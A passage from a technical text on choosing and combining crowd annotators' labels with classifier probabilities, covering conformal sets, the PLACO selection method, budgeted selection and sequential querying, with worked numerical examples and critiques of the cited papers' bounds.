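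*Cheaper and Better* (2015) reports a real case in which extra workers lowered accuracy. Thirty-one workers answered 75 multiple-choice questions on general knowledge, ten of which tested each worker's reliability. The researchers ranked the workers by their test results, added them one at a time from the top, and combined their answers with expectation-maximisation. Accuracy rose and then fell. The researchers suggest that the weaker workers distorted the algorithm's estimates of reliability. In their simulations, every method became more accurate as the number of test questions grew from 3 to 45, which is consistent with this explanation.

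Shared errors are another possible cause, and the greedy rule can help with them by luck. In an example from the section on combining labels, A calls image 1 "dog", B calls it "deer" and two others copy B. The independence rule wrongly chooses deer. The greedy rule gives dog a product of 4 and deer a product of 1.5³ = 3.4, so it keeps A's label and correctly chooses dog. With one more copy, the product for deer rises to 5.1 and the greedy rule also chooses deer.

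Majority voting can lose accuracy even with perfect estimates of each annotator's accuracy, because it gives all annotators the same weight. Suppose one annotator is right 90% of the time on a two-class task and two others are right 60% of the time, with independent errors. The majority is right only 79% of the time, which is worse than using the first annotator alone. If the classes are equally likely beforehand, Bayes' rule gives the first annotator enough weight to outvote the other two, so accuracy stays at 90%.

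In *The Majority Vote Paradigm Shift*, Purificato, Bucarelli and colleagues (2025) show when majority voting is optimal. For two classes and an odd number of annotators who all have the same error rate ϱ on both classes, it matches Bayes' rule on every item if and only if the frequency of each class lies between ϱ and 1 − ϱ. The same reasoning applies when a classifier's probability replaces the class frequency. For example, if annotators are right 80% of the time and the classifier gives dog a probability of 0.90, the answer should stay dog even when two of three annotators vote against it, but majority voting would change it.

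Singh and colleagues' own experiments used CIFAR-10H and a small network that was right on 56.74% of images. They tried groups of 5, 10 and 15 annotators who were each right 70% of the time, and groups of 4, 7 and 13 with accuracies between 50% and 80%. Besides the greedy rule, they tested using everyone's label, keeping each annotator with a probability of one half, and a version of the greedy rule that uses the true class. This last version mainly discards wrong labels, which no working system could identify so reliably. It shows how much accuracy perfect selection could add, but a high score isn't evidence that a rule with a stand-in class works.

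They also varied the number of images used to train the combination. This kind of experiment can help a builder find out why dropping labels improves results. If the gain disappears as gold labels accumulate, errors in the confusion matrices probably caused it. If the gain persists, shared errors or a poorly calibrated classifier are more likely causes, and correcting those directly is better than discarding labels.

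### Conformal sets

Paat and Shen adapt the greedy rule by having the classifier narrow down the options first. The resulting shortlist of classes is called a conformal set. A builder chooses a tolerance α, the share of images on which the shortlist may miss the true class, and then proceeds as follows:

1. Take l calibration images with gold labels and give each one a score of 1 − m_y, where y is its true class. A high score means that the classifier gave the true class a low probability.
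2. Sort the scores from lowest to highest and take the one in position (l + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, as the threshold.
3. For a new image, put every class whose score 1 − m_j is no higher than the threshold into the set.

With 99 calibration images and a tolerance of 10%, the threshold is the 90th lowest score. If that score is 0.85, each image's set contains every class to which the classifier gives a probability of at least 0.15. The set is then {dog, deer} for images 1 and 3, and {dog} for image 2.

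If the new images resemble the calibration images, the set contains the true class at least 90% of the time. This guarantee holds even if the classifier isn't calibrated, though a poor classifier produces larger sets. But the guarantee holds only on average over all images, so the sets can miss the true class much more often on rare classes or dim images.

Choosing from a shortlist can improve an annotator's answers because the classifier has already ruled out some classes. With cat ruled out, suppose that A, shown a deer, picks dog and deer in the same 1 to 8 ratio as before. A is then right 0.80/0.90 = 89% of the time when the true class is on the list. On image 3 the list contains the true class with probability 0.95, so A is right 84% of the time instead of 80%.

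Paat and Shen's selection algorithm needs two rounds of answers. In the first round, every annotator chooses from all the classes. The algorithm drops anyone whose label is outside the conformal set and rescales each confusion matrix to the classes in the set. It then picks a stand-in class from the set, as the greedy rule does, and keeps the annotators whose odds for that class exceed 1. In the second round, those annotators choose only from the set, and a majority vote decides. If annotators charge for each answer, this costs more than collecting every label once.

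The theoretical support for the algorithm is weak. Paat and Shen prove their own lower bound using the same replacement of φ_lj with 1 − φ_ly. This replacement is valid if the rescaled entries for each answer sum to 1 across the possible true classes, as in the paper's formula, but it isn't generally valid if they sum to 1 across the answers for each true class, as in the paper's description of the algorithm.

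According to a second result, conformal sets give a better bound than the full list of classes. The result assumes that no set misses the true class and that narrowing the options raises the product of the annotators' odds by more than 1. Because odds can't be negative, the new product must then exceed 1, which makes the new bound 100%. The result therefore assumes perfect accuracy and can't explain a gain in an experiment.

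### Results with five annotators

Paat and Shen compared their method with earlier ones on CIFAR-10H, using five annotators and three networks. They used 1,000 images for calibration and 1,000 for estimating the confusion matrices, and averaged the results over ten runs. A single annotator was right on about 95.24% of images. The table gives the percentage of correct final answers:

| | DenseNet | ResNet | PreResNet |
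|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier alone | 96.29 | 92.70 | 94.41 |
| One label merged with the classifier | 97.81 | 97.22 | 97.56 |
| One annotator choosing from a conformal set | 97.70 | 96.63 | 97.05 |
| Five annotators, greedy rule | 95.15 | 95.18 | 95.25 |
| Five annotators, mode rule | 97.93 | 97.23 | 97.48 |
| Five annotators, conformal sets and selection | 98.48 | 98.48 | 98.10 |

The greedy rule did surprisingly badly. With DenseNet, it used labels from five people and a classifier that was 96.29% accurate, but its own accuracy was only 95.15%. Merging one label with the classifier gave 97.81%. The greedy rule's accuracy was also nearly the same for all three networks and close to that of a single annotator, which suggests that the classifier had little effect on the result.

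Zero counts in the confusion matrices could produce this pattern. Paat and Shen estimate the matrices from counts, without a prior. An annotator who labels every gold image of a ship correctly then gets a φ of 1 for that class and infinite odds, which outweigh any number of annotators with an estimate of 95%. If the same annotator has never labeled anything else a ship, the zero counts also rule out every other class whenever that annotator answers "ship". The experiment doesn't test this explanation, but a prior of the kind described earlier would prevent both effects.

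The mode rule reduces the annotators' labels to the most common one before merging. Singh and colleagues describe a rule of this type that takes the label from the most accurate annotator among those who gave the most common answer. Reducing five labels to one discards the difference between a unanimous vote and a three-to-two vote. For every network in the table, the mode rule is within 0.12 percentage points of merging a single label, so the other four labels added almost nothing.

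Paat and Shen's method had the highest accuracy with all three networks. For every 100 images classified with DenseNet, it got 0.67 more right than merging one label did, but it needed at least 400 more labels. The extra labels are worth buying only if a mistake costs at least about 600 times as much as a label.

The comparison leaves out the most informative alternative, merging all five labels with the classifier's probabilities by Bayes' rule, using matrices estimated with a prior. Without it, we can't tell how much of the gain comes from selecting annotators and how much from having five labels and a shortlist. Paat and Shen do compare their selection with letting all the annotators choose from the conformal set, but they again combine the choices by majority vote. As shown above, dropping weak annotators can improve a majority vote even when it would not improve a merger by Bayes' rule.

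That advantage over using everyone also depended on having enough calibration data. On CIFAR-10H, it was statistically significant in all the main comparisons, but not with only 100 calibration images (p = 0.09). On ImageNet-16H, the difference was not significant with the smallest calibration set, 180 images (p = 0.93), but was significant with 240 or more.

No annotator in these experiments saw a shortlist. Paat and Shen simulated the second-round answers using confusion matrices estimated from real labels and rescaled to the classes in the set, as in the calculation for A above. These answers depend on the true class but not on how hard the picture is, so simulated annotators are less likely than real ones to get the same difficult image wrong. This makes a majority vote look better than it would be in practice. The simulation also assumes that removing some options leaves people's relative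 preferences among the others unchanged, but the classifier's choice of which options to keep might influence real annotators.

The tolerance matters as well. In the main CIFAR-10H experiment it was 0.1% with 1,000 calibration images, so the threshold was simply the highest of the 1,000 scores and depended on the one image that the classifier handled worst. With DenseNet, the sets contained 3.75 of the ten classes on average. In a separate test with 2,000 calibration images, Paat and Shen raised the tolerance:

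| Tolerance | 1% | 3% | 5% | 7% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average number of classes in the set | 1.17 | 1.01 | 0.97 | 0.94 |
| Accuracy | 98.48% | 97.00% | 94.93% | 92.92% |

Accuracy falls by almost as much as the tolerance rises, because annotators can't give the right answer when it isn't in the set. At tolerances of 5% and above, the sets average fewer than one class because some are empty.

At a tolerance of 1%, accuracy was as high as in the main experiment, but the sets averaged only 1.17 classes, so annotators had a choice on no more than about a fifth of the images. When an image has only one option, the final answer is known before anyone responds, so the system could have skipped all five annotators on those images without changing its answer.

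## Selecting annotators before paying for any label

The methods in the previous section need every annotator's label before they can choose which to use. PLACO, which Mallela and colleagues first presented at a conference in October 2024, predicts the labels instead, so only the annotators it selects need to be paid. A more direct approach is to calculate the merged answer's expected accuracy for every possible set of annotators, subtract each set's fees, and choose the set with the highest result.

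### How PLACO works

PLACO uses the classifier's probabilities for the image and each annotator's confusion matrix. For every image, it takes these steps:

1. Predict each annotator's label. If errors are conditionally independent, the annotator answers l with probability Σ_j φ_lj m_j. The prediction, h, is the most probable answer.
2. Find a, the annotator's accuracy on the class they recognise least well.
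3. For each class j, give the annotator the value V(j) = (φ_hj + 2a − 1) / (2 − φ_hj − 2a).
4. For each class, multiply the values of all the annotators. The class with the largest product becomes the stand-in for the true class.
5. Select every annotator whose value for the stand-in exceeds 1. If nobody's does, select the annotator with the highest value.
6. Buy the selected annotators' labels and merge them with the classifier's probabilities by Bayes' rule.

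The formula's value in step 3 is replaced by 10⁻⁹ if φ_hj + 2a is 1 or less, and by 10⁹ if it is 2 or more. Annotators who are right on fewer than half of all images get 10⁻⁹ for every class.

On image 1, A would answer "dog" with probability 0.45, "deer" with 0.38 and "cat" with 0.17, so the predicted label is "dog". The prediction for B is also "dog", with probability 0.40. Their values are:

| | φ_hj + 2a for dog | Value for dog | φ_hj + 2a for cat or deer | Value for cat or deer |
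|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.4 | 10⁹ | 1.7 | 2.33 |
| B | 1.8 | 4 | 1.4 | 0.67 |

Dog has by far the largest product, so PLACO uses it as the stand-in. Both annotators' values for dog exceed 1, and PLACO selects both. The predicted labels for images 2 and 3 are also "dog", so the values and the selection are the same. PLACO pays 0.13 for labels on image 2, where the classifier gives its answer a probability of 95% and neither label could change the answer.

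### A bound that fails when the prediction is right

The values are meant to be lower bounds on the annotators' odds in Singh and colleagues' accuracy bound. The reasoning applies to an annotator who labels the image correctly, whose odds are φ_yy/(1 − φ_yy) if y is the true class.

Suppose that PLACO has predicted some other label h for this annotator. The entries φ_yy and φ_hy are in the same column of the confusion matrix, so they sum to at most 1, and φ_hy ≤ 1 − φ_yy. Therefore φ_yy − φ_hy ≥ 2φ_yy − 1. Since φ_yy is at least a,

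φ_yy ≥ φ_hy + 2a − 1.

Converting both sides to odds gives the formula for V.

The argument fails if PLACO predicts the label correctly. Then h and y are the same class, φ_hy and φ_yy are the same entry, and the inequality reduces to a ≤ 0.5, which is false for any annotator who recognises every class more than half the time. For B it would require 0.6 to be at least 0.8, so the supposed lower bound on B's odds is 4 when the true odds are 1.5. For A it would require 0.8 to be at least 1.4, which is not a possible probability.

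The value of 10⁹ comes from this mistake. When h differs from j, φ_hj is at most 1 − a, so φ_hj + 2a is at most 1 + a and can't reach 2 unless the annotator is perfect. For any other annotator, the special case occurs only when h and j are the same class, where the proof fails.

The odds here can be computed directly from the matrix, so they don't need a bound. If the stand-in is the true class and the annotator is right, the label must be the stand-in, and its odds are φ_jj/(1 − φ_jj). These are 4 for A and 1.5 for B. With these odds, PLACO would still select both annotators on all three images, so this correction alone doesn't stop it from buying useless labels.

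The correction also does not settle whether the annotator will be right. PLACO assumes that any annotator with an overall accuracy of at least 50% will be. It therefore assumes B will be right, although B is wrong on 40% of images. The odds for a wrong label from B are 0.20/0.80, or 0.25.

### The same annotators on every image

Both predicted labels in the example match the classifier's top class. This always happens with annotators who are better than chance, equally reliable on every class, and whose errors are spread evenly over the wrong classes. For them, φ_hj + 2a equals 3a when j is the predicted label, and V exceeds 1 whenever a exceeds 0.5. PLACO therefore selects all such annotators who are right more than half the time, on every image. The classifier's probabilities affect the selection only through which class ranks first, and for these annotators the top class doesn't change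 who is selected.

When errors are uneven, the predictions can differ between annotators and the selection can vary. But any annotator who recognises every class more than 75% of the time has a 2a above 1.5, which is enough to be selected whatever the predicted label.

Fees don't affect the greedy selection either. PLACO adds up the fees of the people it chose, but only to report the cost. With a pool of 15 annotators like B, it would select all 15 for every image, for a total fee of 0.45 per image. Even if the merged answer were always right, the net score would be 0.55 per image, below the 0.95 and 0.75 that the classifier gets by itself on images 2 and 3.

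Step 5 also guarantees that somebody is asked about every image, which is most wasteful when the classifier is accurate. *Residual Expertise Is Not Decision Value* (2026) compared seven pretrained classifiers with 50 CIFAR-10H annotators on ten yes-or-no tasks, each separating one class from the rest. In the tenth of cases where the annotators' answers disagreed most with the classifier, the decision based on the classifier alone was still the best one 94.5% to 96.9% of the time, depending on how false positives and false negatives were weighted.

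### Results with 5 to 15 annotators

Mallela and colleagues tested PLACO on CIFAR-10H and ImageNet-16H, with simulated pools of 5, 7, 10 and 15 annotators whose accuracies ranged from 30% to 90%. The classifiers were right on only 56.74% and 43.40% of images. Asking an annotator about every image is much less wasteful with classifiers this weak than with a modern classifier.

PLACO's predictions matched the annotators' real labels 25% to 35% of the time. This beat three simpler methods: guessing at random, always predicting the answer with the largest entry in the annotator's matrix, and picking one of the classifier's top classes at random and predicting the annotator's usual answer for it.

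We would expect a match rate of about a third from these classifiers. If the prediction is usually the classifier's top class, it matches the annotator's label mainly when both are right. For an annotator with 60% accuracy whose errors are independent of the classifier's, both are right on 34% of CIFAR-10H images (0.60 × 0.567) and 26% of ImageNet-16H images (0.60 × 0.434). The classifier's lower accuracy on ImageNet-16H could explain most of the difference between the datasets, so the number of classes and the supply of labelled images may matter less than the researchers suggest.

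They compared the selected groups with those chosen by Singh and colleagues' greedy rule, which requires paying for every annotator's label. PLACO's greedy version was about as accurate at a significantly lower cost, even though most of its predictions were wrong. This may be because the predictions have little influence on who is selected. The simulated annotators were about equally accurate on every class, so PLACO would tend to keep those with accuracy above 50% and drop the rest. In a pool with accuracies spread evenly from 30% to 90%, that would remove a third of the annotators and, on average, a third of the fees.

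A builder could get a similar saving by measuring each annotator's accuracy once and never asking anyone below 50%. The experiments don't include this baseline, so we can't tell from them whether predicting labels for each image helps. They also don't include a comparison with combining everyone's labels by Bayes' rule. Matching the greedy rule is a modest achievement, because that rule can be less accurate than a single annotator.

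Each annotator's fee was a random number between zero and the number of classes, and the experiments assigned no cost to mistakes. The results therefore show how accuracy varies with spending, but not whether the labels were worth buying. The researchers call random fees a worst case and expect PLACO to do better when fees depend on accuracy. Under a tight budget, it seems at least as likely to do worse, because random fees make some of the best annotators cheap, and those bargains disappear if better annotators charge more.

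Still, PLACO can choose annotators before it has any labels for the image. It also runs quickly on large pools, and a second version, described below, keeps spending under a fixed limit.

### The expected accuracy of a set

The expected value of a single label, explained earlier, extends directly to a set of annotators. For every combination of replies they might give, the merged answer is the class with the largest product of m_j and the matching entries of their matrices. Adding up these largest products gives

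expected accuracy of the set = Σ over all combinations of replies of max_j (m_j × φ_lj for the first reply × φ_lj for the second × …).

For A and B there are nine combinations. On image 1 the largest products are:

| | B answers "cat" | B answers "dog" | B answers "deer" |
|---|---|---|---|
| A answers "cat" | 0.048 | 0.030 | 0.024 |
| A answers "dog" | 0.080 | 0.240 | 0.080 |
| A answers "deer" | 0.064 | 0.064 | 0.192 |

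They add up to 0.822. The same calculation gives 0.95 for image 2 and 0.857 for image 3. Subtracting the fees gives the net score of every possible set:

| Annotators asked | Image 1 | Image 2 | Image 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0.500 | **0.950** | **0.750** |
| A | **0.700** | 0.850 | 0.735 |
| B | 0.610 | 0.920 | 0.720 |
| A and B | 0.692 | 0.820 | 0.727 |

The best choice, in bold, is to ask A about image 1 and nobody about the other two, for a total of 2.40. PLACO asks both annotators about every image and gets 2.239, only slightly more than the classifier's 2.20 without help. PLACO's final answers are more accurate (2.63 expected correct answers compared with 2.50), but it spends 0.39 on labels instead of 0.10.

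The value of a set can be smaller or larger than the sum of its members' values. On image 1, A's label is worth 0.30 and B's is worth 0.14, but together they are worth only 0.322 because they often provide the same information. On image 3, B's label is worth nothing by itself, yet it adds 0.022 to the value of A's.

A small calculation shows how many weak annotators are worth hiring. Suppose that the pool contains only annotators like B, with independent errors, and the system has to label image 1:

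| Labels bought | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected accuracy | 0.500 | 0.640 | 0.696 | 0.742 | 0.780 | 0.812 | 0.836 |
| Net score | 0.500 | 0.610 | 0.636 | 0.652 | 0.660 | 0.662 | 0.656 |

The net score peaks at five labels. Five people like B are slightly more accurate than A alone (0.812 compared with 0.80), but they cost 0.15 instead of 0.10, so A is still the better choice.

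### Accuracy on each class

A set of annotators that gives higher accuracy on average can do much worse on a particular class. With A's label alone, the merged answer for image 1 is right 80% of the time, whichever animal the image shows. Adding B raises this to 86% if the image shows a dog or a deer, but lowers it to 48% if it shows a cat. The classifier gives "cat" a low probability, so the merged answer is now "cat" only when both annotators choose that label.

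A builder who cares about rare classes can limit the error for each class and look for the cheapest set of annotators that meets every limit. Dean, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-LLM Query Optimization*, study this problem with language models in place of annotators. The prior probabilities, answer probabilities and fees have the same roles as here, but the plan also decides how many times to query each model. They prove that finding the cheapest plan is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case quickly.

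Their solution replaces the exact error with an upper bound that is easy to calculate. For two classes y and y′, each label multiplies a bound on the chance of confusing them by

M(s) = Σ_l φ_ly^(1−s) × φ_ly′^s,

where s is a number between 0 and 1 chosen to make the whole bound as small as possible. A factor near 1 means that the annotator can hardly tell the two classes apart. With s = 0.5, the factor is 0.67 for A and 0.89 for B, so it takes about 3.6 labels from people like B to reduce the bound as much as one label from A. Those labels would cost 0.108 in total, close to A's fee of 0.10.

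The bound is very loose for small sets. Averaged over the three classes, it puts the error of A and B on image 1 at no more than about 92%, while the true figure is 17.8%. Dean and colleagues prove that as the error limits approach zero, the extra cost of planning with the bound becomes a negligible share of the total. The bound therefore suits strict limits and many labels better than a choice between one label and two. The theory also assumes that repeated answers from one model are independent once the class is known, which would rarely be true of a person asked about the same picture twice.

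### Large pools

The exact calculation soon becomes impractical as the pool of annotators grows. With K classes and n annotators, the full set can give Kⁿ combinations of replies, and all possible sets together can give (K + 1)ⁿ. For ten classes and five annotators, the total across all sets is 161,051, which a computer can easily handle for each image. For 15 annotators, it is about 4 quadrillion.

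Fees can rule out many sets of annotators without any calculation. No set can raise accuracy by more than 1 − m_max, the classifier's chance of being wrong, so if a mistake costs 1, any set whose fees exceed 1 − m_max is too expensive. For image 2, this limit is 0.05. If 15 annotators each charge 0.03, any two of them exceed the limit, which leaves 16 options to check (each annotator alone, or nobody) instead of 32,768. The search is shortest for images on which the classifier is most confident.

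In *On Optimality of Jury Selection in Crowdsourcing*, Zheng, Cheng and colleagues (2015) prove that calculating the expected accuracy of even one set of workers is NP-hard when Bayes' rule combines their answers. They also develop a faster approximation for yes-or-no questions. A vote from a worker with accuracy q adds ln(q/(1 − q)) to the evidence for the answer that worker chose. The method rounds these amounts to evenly spaced values, so many combinations of votes have the same total. It can then process the workers one at a time, storing the probability of each total instead of every combination.

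With at least 200 rounding steps per worker, the result is less than one percentage point below the exact figure. In Zheng and colleagues' tests, the calculation took under 2.5 seconds for 500 workers. They also prove that a prior probability has the same effect as adding a worker whose accuracy equals that probability. In a two-class task, a calibrated classifier that assigns 75% probability to its answer can therefore be treated as a free worker who is right 75% of the time.

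They found that predicted and actual accuracy were very similar for groups of 3 to 20 workers on 600 tweets, each of which 20 workers had labelled as positive or not. But they had estimated the workers' accuracies from the same answers, and 67 of the 128 workers had labelled only 20 tweets, so new tweets would be a harder test. The method extends to confusion matrices by tracking one total for each rival class, but ten classes require nine totals at once, and the number of combinations to store grows quickly.

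Simulation is simpler when there are many classes. The program draws a true class from the classifier's probabilities, draws each annotator's reply from the matching column of their confusion matrix, merges the replies and records the highest merged probability. The average over many draws estimates the set's expected accuracy. With 10,000 draws, the standard error is at most half a percentage point. On image 1, the net scores for A alone and for A and B together differ by 0.008, so the estimates may be too imprecise to show which is better, but the wrong choice would lower the net score by only that amount.

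### Greedy searches

Simulation makes it practical to evaluate one set of annotators, but there may still be too many sets to try. One shortcut is to start with an empty set and keep adding the annotator who raises the net score most, until no addition helps. This finds the best set for each of the three example images.

The search can fail when labels are useful only together. If annotators like B charged 0.01 each, one label on image 3 would be worth nothing, so the search would stop. Two labels would be worth 0.042 for a total fee of 0.02, because two answers of "deer" are enough to overturn the classifier's prediction. The search would find this pair if it checked pairs of annotators as well as individuals.

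*ThriftLLM* (Huang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) analyses greedy selection of language models under a budget. The paper proves that adding a model never lowers a set's expected accuracy, but that the gain from adding it can be larger for a bigger set, as with B on image 3. Standard guarantees for greedy methods don't apply because they require that the gain never increases as the set grows.

They also show that choosing by gain per unit of cost can give arbitrarily bad results. A mild case occurs in the running example if the budget for image 1 is 0.10. B's label raises expected accuracy by 0.14 and costs 0.03, a gain of 4.7 per unit of cost. A's label raises it by 0.30 and costs 0.10, a gain of 3 per unit. The greedy rule buys B's label first, which leaves too little money for A's. Expected accuracy is then 0.64, whereas buying A's label would have given 0.80.

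Huang and colleagues avoid this by producing three candidates and keeping the one with the highest expected accuracy:

- the most accurate single model within the budget;
- the set that the greedy rule finds using expected accuracy;
- the set that the greedy rule finds using the probability that at least one model is right, 1 − Π(1 − p_i), where p_i is the accuracy of model i.

The last of these probabilities is never lower than the set's expected accuracy, and each addition raises it by less as the set grows, which makes a guarantee possible. But the guaranteed accuracy is only about 39% of the best achievable accuracy, multiplied by a ratio that depends on how much the substitute overstates the true accuracy. If that ratio is 1 and the best set is right 80% of the time, the guaranteed accuracy is 31%, slightly worse than guessing at random among three classes. The comparison with the best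 single model is still worth copying, since it takes almost no extra work and fixes the example above.

Simple searches often come close to the best set. Zheng and colleagues used simulated annealing, which repeatedly swaps people in and out of the set and sometimes accepts a worse set to avoid getting stuck. With 11 candidates, its accuracy was within 0.01 percentage points of the best possible in 93% of 10,000 trials, and never more than 3 points below it. *Ensemble Routing for Prompt-Adaptive Cost-Aware LLM Inference* (2026) ranks language models individually and considers only the top one, three, five or seven. For a pool of 15, that leaves four sets to compare instead of 16,383. On two benchmarks, its results for a given cost were similar to those of an exhaustive search.

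Ranking by accuracy has some theoretical support. Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu (2026) prove in *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* that the k most accurate sources form the best set of k when there are two equally likely classes, errors are independent, and each source is equally reliable on both classes.

With more classes, it matters which ones an annotator confuses. If the classes are equally common, an annotator who recognises every cat but guesses between dog and deer is right 67% of the time, compared with B's 60%. But on image 1, where the main doubt is between dog and deer, this annotator's label raises expected accuracy only to 0.60, while B's raises it to 0.64.

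Shared errors also undermine the ranking, because a second accurate annotator who makes the same mistakes as the first adds little. Turkmen and colleagues calculate how much this can limit accuracy. In their model, each source errs when a hidden score falls below a threshold, and the scores of any two sources have correlation ρ. If every source is right 80% of the time and ρ is 0.5, the error of the merged answer never falls below about 12%, however many sources the system consults. If ρ is 0.1, the lower limit is 0.4%.

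They therefore add sources one at a time according to how much new information each provides about the true class. On two sets of exam questions and one of film reviews, this worked better than choosing the most accurate sources. But more information doesn't always improve the decision. B's label provides some information about image 3 but can't change the answer by itself. *Bayesian Inference for Correlated Human Experts and Classifiers* uses simulation to estimate what further expert labels are worth to the decision when experts' errors are correlated. On CIFAR-10H, ImageNet-16H and two medical tasks, it substantially reduced the cost of expert labels while keeping accuracy high.

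### Choosing under a fixed budget

Many customers find it easier to set a budget than to put a price on a mistake. *Whom to Ask?* (2012) poses the problem of choosing a group of people within a budget, before any of them has answered, when a majority vote will decide the result. *Cheaper and Better* treats a similar choice as an optimisation problem and finds that a few good workers can perform as well as a much larger crowd.

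Zheng and colleagues solve the problem for merging by Bayes' rule and give the customer a table of what each budget would buy. Their example has seven workers and a yes-or-no question to which the customer gives a 70% prior probability of "yes". The accuracies in the table, however, are the ones that Bayes' rule gives when both answers are equally likely beforehand:

| Budget | Accuracy of the chosen workers | Cost | Accuracy of the merged answer |
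|---|---|---|---|
| $5 | 75%, 60% | $5 | 75% |
| $10 | 80%, 75% | $9 | 80% |
| $15 | 80%, 75%, 70% | $14 | 84.5% |
| $20 | 80%, 77%, 75%, 60% | $20 | 86.95% |

Such a table shows customers what extra spending buys. Going from $14 to $20 adds 2.45 percentage points of accuracy, which is about $245 for each mistake avoided. The example also shows a weakness of maximising accuracy within a budget. In each of the first two rows, the less accurate worker adds nothing, because with only two workers and no prior preference, the merged answer can follow the more accurate worker. The customer could get the same 75% for $3 and 80% for $6 by hiring only that worker. A builder should therefore choose the cheapest set among those with the same accuracy.

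PLACO's version for fixed budgets is an integer program, an optimisation problem in which some variables must be whole numbers. Each annotator i has a variable e_i, which is 1 if the system asks them and 0 if it doesn't. With c_i for the annotator's fee, B for the budget and y* for the stand-in class, the program is

maximise Σ_i e_i × log V_i(y*), subject to Σ_i c_i e_i ≤ B.

This is the knapsack problem of packing the most valuable items within a weight limit, and standard software solves it quickly for pools of this size. Unlike the greedy version, this one may select no annotators.

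The faulty bound causes more harm here because the program depends on the size of each value, not just on whether it exceeds 1. Among annotators with even errors, everyone who is right at least two thirds of the time gets the same value of 10⁹. Suppose the budget for image 1 is 0.20. It can pay for either one annotator who charges 0.20 and is right 99% of the time, or two who charge 0.10 each and are each right 70% of the time. The program picks the two weaker annotators because they have twice the total log value, and expected accuracy is 78% instead of 99%. Using the correct odds, φ_jj/(1 − φ_jj), would reverse this choice.

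In the experiments, the budget for each image was 0.05 times the number of annotators times the number of classes. With five annotators and ten classes, the budget is 2.5, half the average fee if fees are spread evenly between 0 and 10. In about 24% of such pools, no annotator would be affordable. With 15 annotators, the budget is 7.5, and at least one annotator is almost always affordable. The program was less accurate than the greedy version when the budget was small, and it improved as the pool grew. Mallela and colleagues attribute this to the budget growing with the pool.

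Giving every image the same budget is inefficient because some images need labels much more than others. Suppose the total budget for the three example images is 0.20. An equal split gives each image 0.067, which is enough to pay only B, and the expected number of correct answers is at most 2.34. Spending the same money on A's labels for images 1 and 3 raises the expected number to 2.585.

To divide a shared budget well, the builder can multiply all fees by a common factor, find the best set of labels for each image at those adjusted fees, and change the factor until total spending fits the budget. With a factor of 0.8, A's label on image 3 is worth 0.085, more than its adjusted fee of 0.08, but adding B's label to A's on image 1 is worth only 0.022, less than its adjusted fee of 0.024. The system buys A's labels for images 1 and 3 and spends exactly 0.20.

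## Asking annotators one at a time

A system that chooses its annotators in advance, as Mallela and colleagues' does, pays all of them even when the first reply makes the others unnecessary. A system can instead ask one annotator, update the probabilities by Bayes' rule, and then decide whether to stop or ask someone else. If delay carries no penalty, the best sequential plan never has a lower net score than the best set chosen in advance, because the system can always ask the same people in turn without stopping early.

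On image 1, the best set was A alone, with a net score of 0.700. Suppose the system asks A first. If A answers "dog" or "deer", that class's probability rises to 89% or 84%, and B's label can't change the prediction. If A answers "cat", which happens 17% of the time, the probabilities become 47% for cat, 29% for dog and 24% for deer. B's label then raises expected accuracy by 0.129 for a fee of 0.03. Asking B only when A answers "cat" gives an accuracy of 0.822, the same as always asking both. The expected fee is 0.10 + 0.17 × 0.03 = 0.105, so the net score is 0.717.

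The order matters. If the system asks B first, its best next step is to ask A unless B answers "dog", and the net score is only 0.698.

### Finding the best policy

A policy is a rule that gives the next step for every combination of replies so far. For a small pool, a program can find the best policy by working backwards from the point where nobody is left to ask. Let p be the current probabilities, R the annotators the system hasn't asked yet, and V(p, R) the highest net score it can still expect, leaving out fees already paid. If a mistake costs 1, then

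V(p, R) = max{ max_j p_j , max over i in R of [ Σ_l P_i(l) × V(p after l, R without i) − fee of i ] }.

The first option is to stop and predict the most probable class. The second is to ask annotator i, who answers l with probability P_i(l) = Σ_j φ_lj p_j, then update the probabilities and continue optimally. When R is empty, stopping is the only option.

The order of past replies doesn't affect the probabilities, so a situation is defined by which annotators have been asked and which of the K answers each one gave. That makes (K + 1)ⁿ situations for n annotators, or 16 in the running example. As with choosing a set in advance, an exact calculation for ten classes is manageable with five annotators but not with 15. There are far fewer situations if the annotators are interchangeable, because only the count of each answer matters. With three classes and 20 such annotators, there are 1,771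 situations instead of about a trillion.

### Looking one label ahead

A rule that takes less computation is to treat the next label as the last. The classifier calculates each remaining annotator's expected value from the current probabilities and subtracts the fee. It then asks the annotator with the highest result, or stops if no result is positive. It repeats the calculation after each reply. On image 1, this rule produces the best policy.

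If the probabilities are correct, the one-step rule never buys a label when stopping would be better, since a label that pays for itself immediately is worth buying whatever happens next. But it can stop too soon. On image 3, A's label is worth 0.085 and costs 0.10, and B's label is worth nothing by itself, so the rule stops at once with a net score of 0.75. The table shows what it misses:

| B's answer on image 3 | Chance of this answer | Cat | Dog | Deer | Value of A's label afterwards |
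|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B not asked | | 0.05 | 0.75 | 0.20 | 0.085 |
| "Cat" | 0.22 | 0.14 | 0.68 | 0.18 | 0.118 |
| "Dog" | 0.50 | 0.02 | 0.90 | 0.08 | 0 |
| "Deer" | 0.28 | 0.04 | 0.54 | 0.43 | 0.289 |

Dog stays the most probable class whatever B answers, but B's answer shows whether A's label is worth its fee or worth nothing. If the system asks B first, and then asks A only when B doesn't say "dog", its accuracy is 0.857. It pays A half the time, so the expected fee is 0.08 and the net score is 0.777. A cheap label that can't change the answer by itself can still be worth buying because it shows when a more expensive one is needed.

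Asking A first gives a net score of 0.746 even with the best use of B afterwards, which is slightly worse than asking nobody. Buying both labels as a pair isn't worthwhile either, because together they raise accuracy by 0.107 but cost 0.13. The gain appears only when the calculation allows the second purchase to depend on the first reply.

Using the best policy on each image gives a total net score of 2.444, compared with 2.40 for the best sets chosen in advance. The expected number of correct answers is 2.63, the same as when both annotators label everything, but fees fall from 0.39 to 0.185.

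Looking two labels ahead is often practical when computing the full recursion isn't. With 15 annotators and ten classes, there are 150 possible first replies and 140 possible second replies after each, or 21,000 combinations. A two-label search would find the policy for image 3, but it would miss a plan that only helps after three labels.

### How often longer lookahead pays

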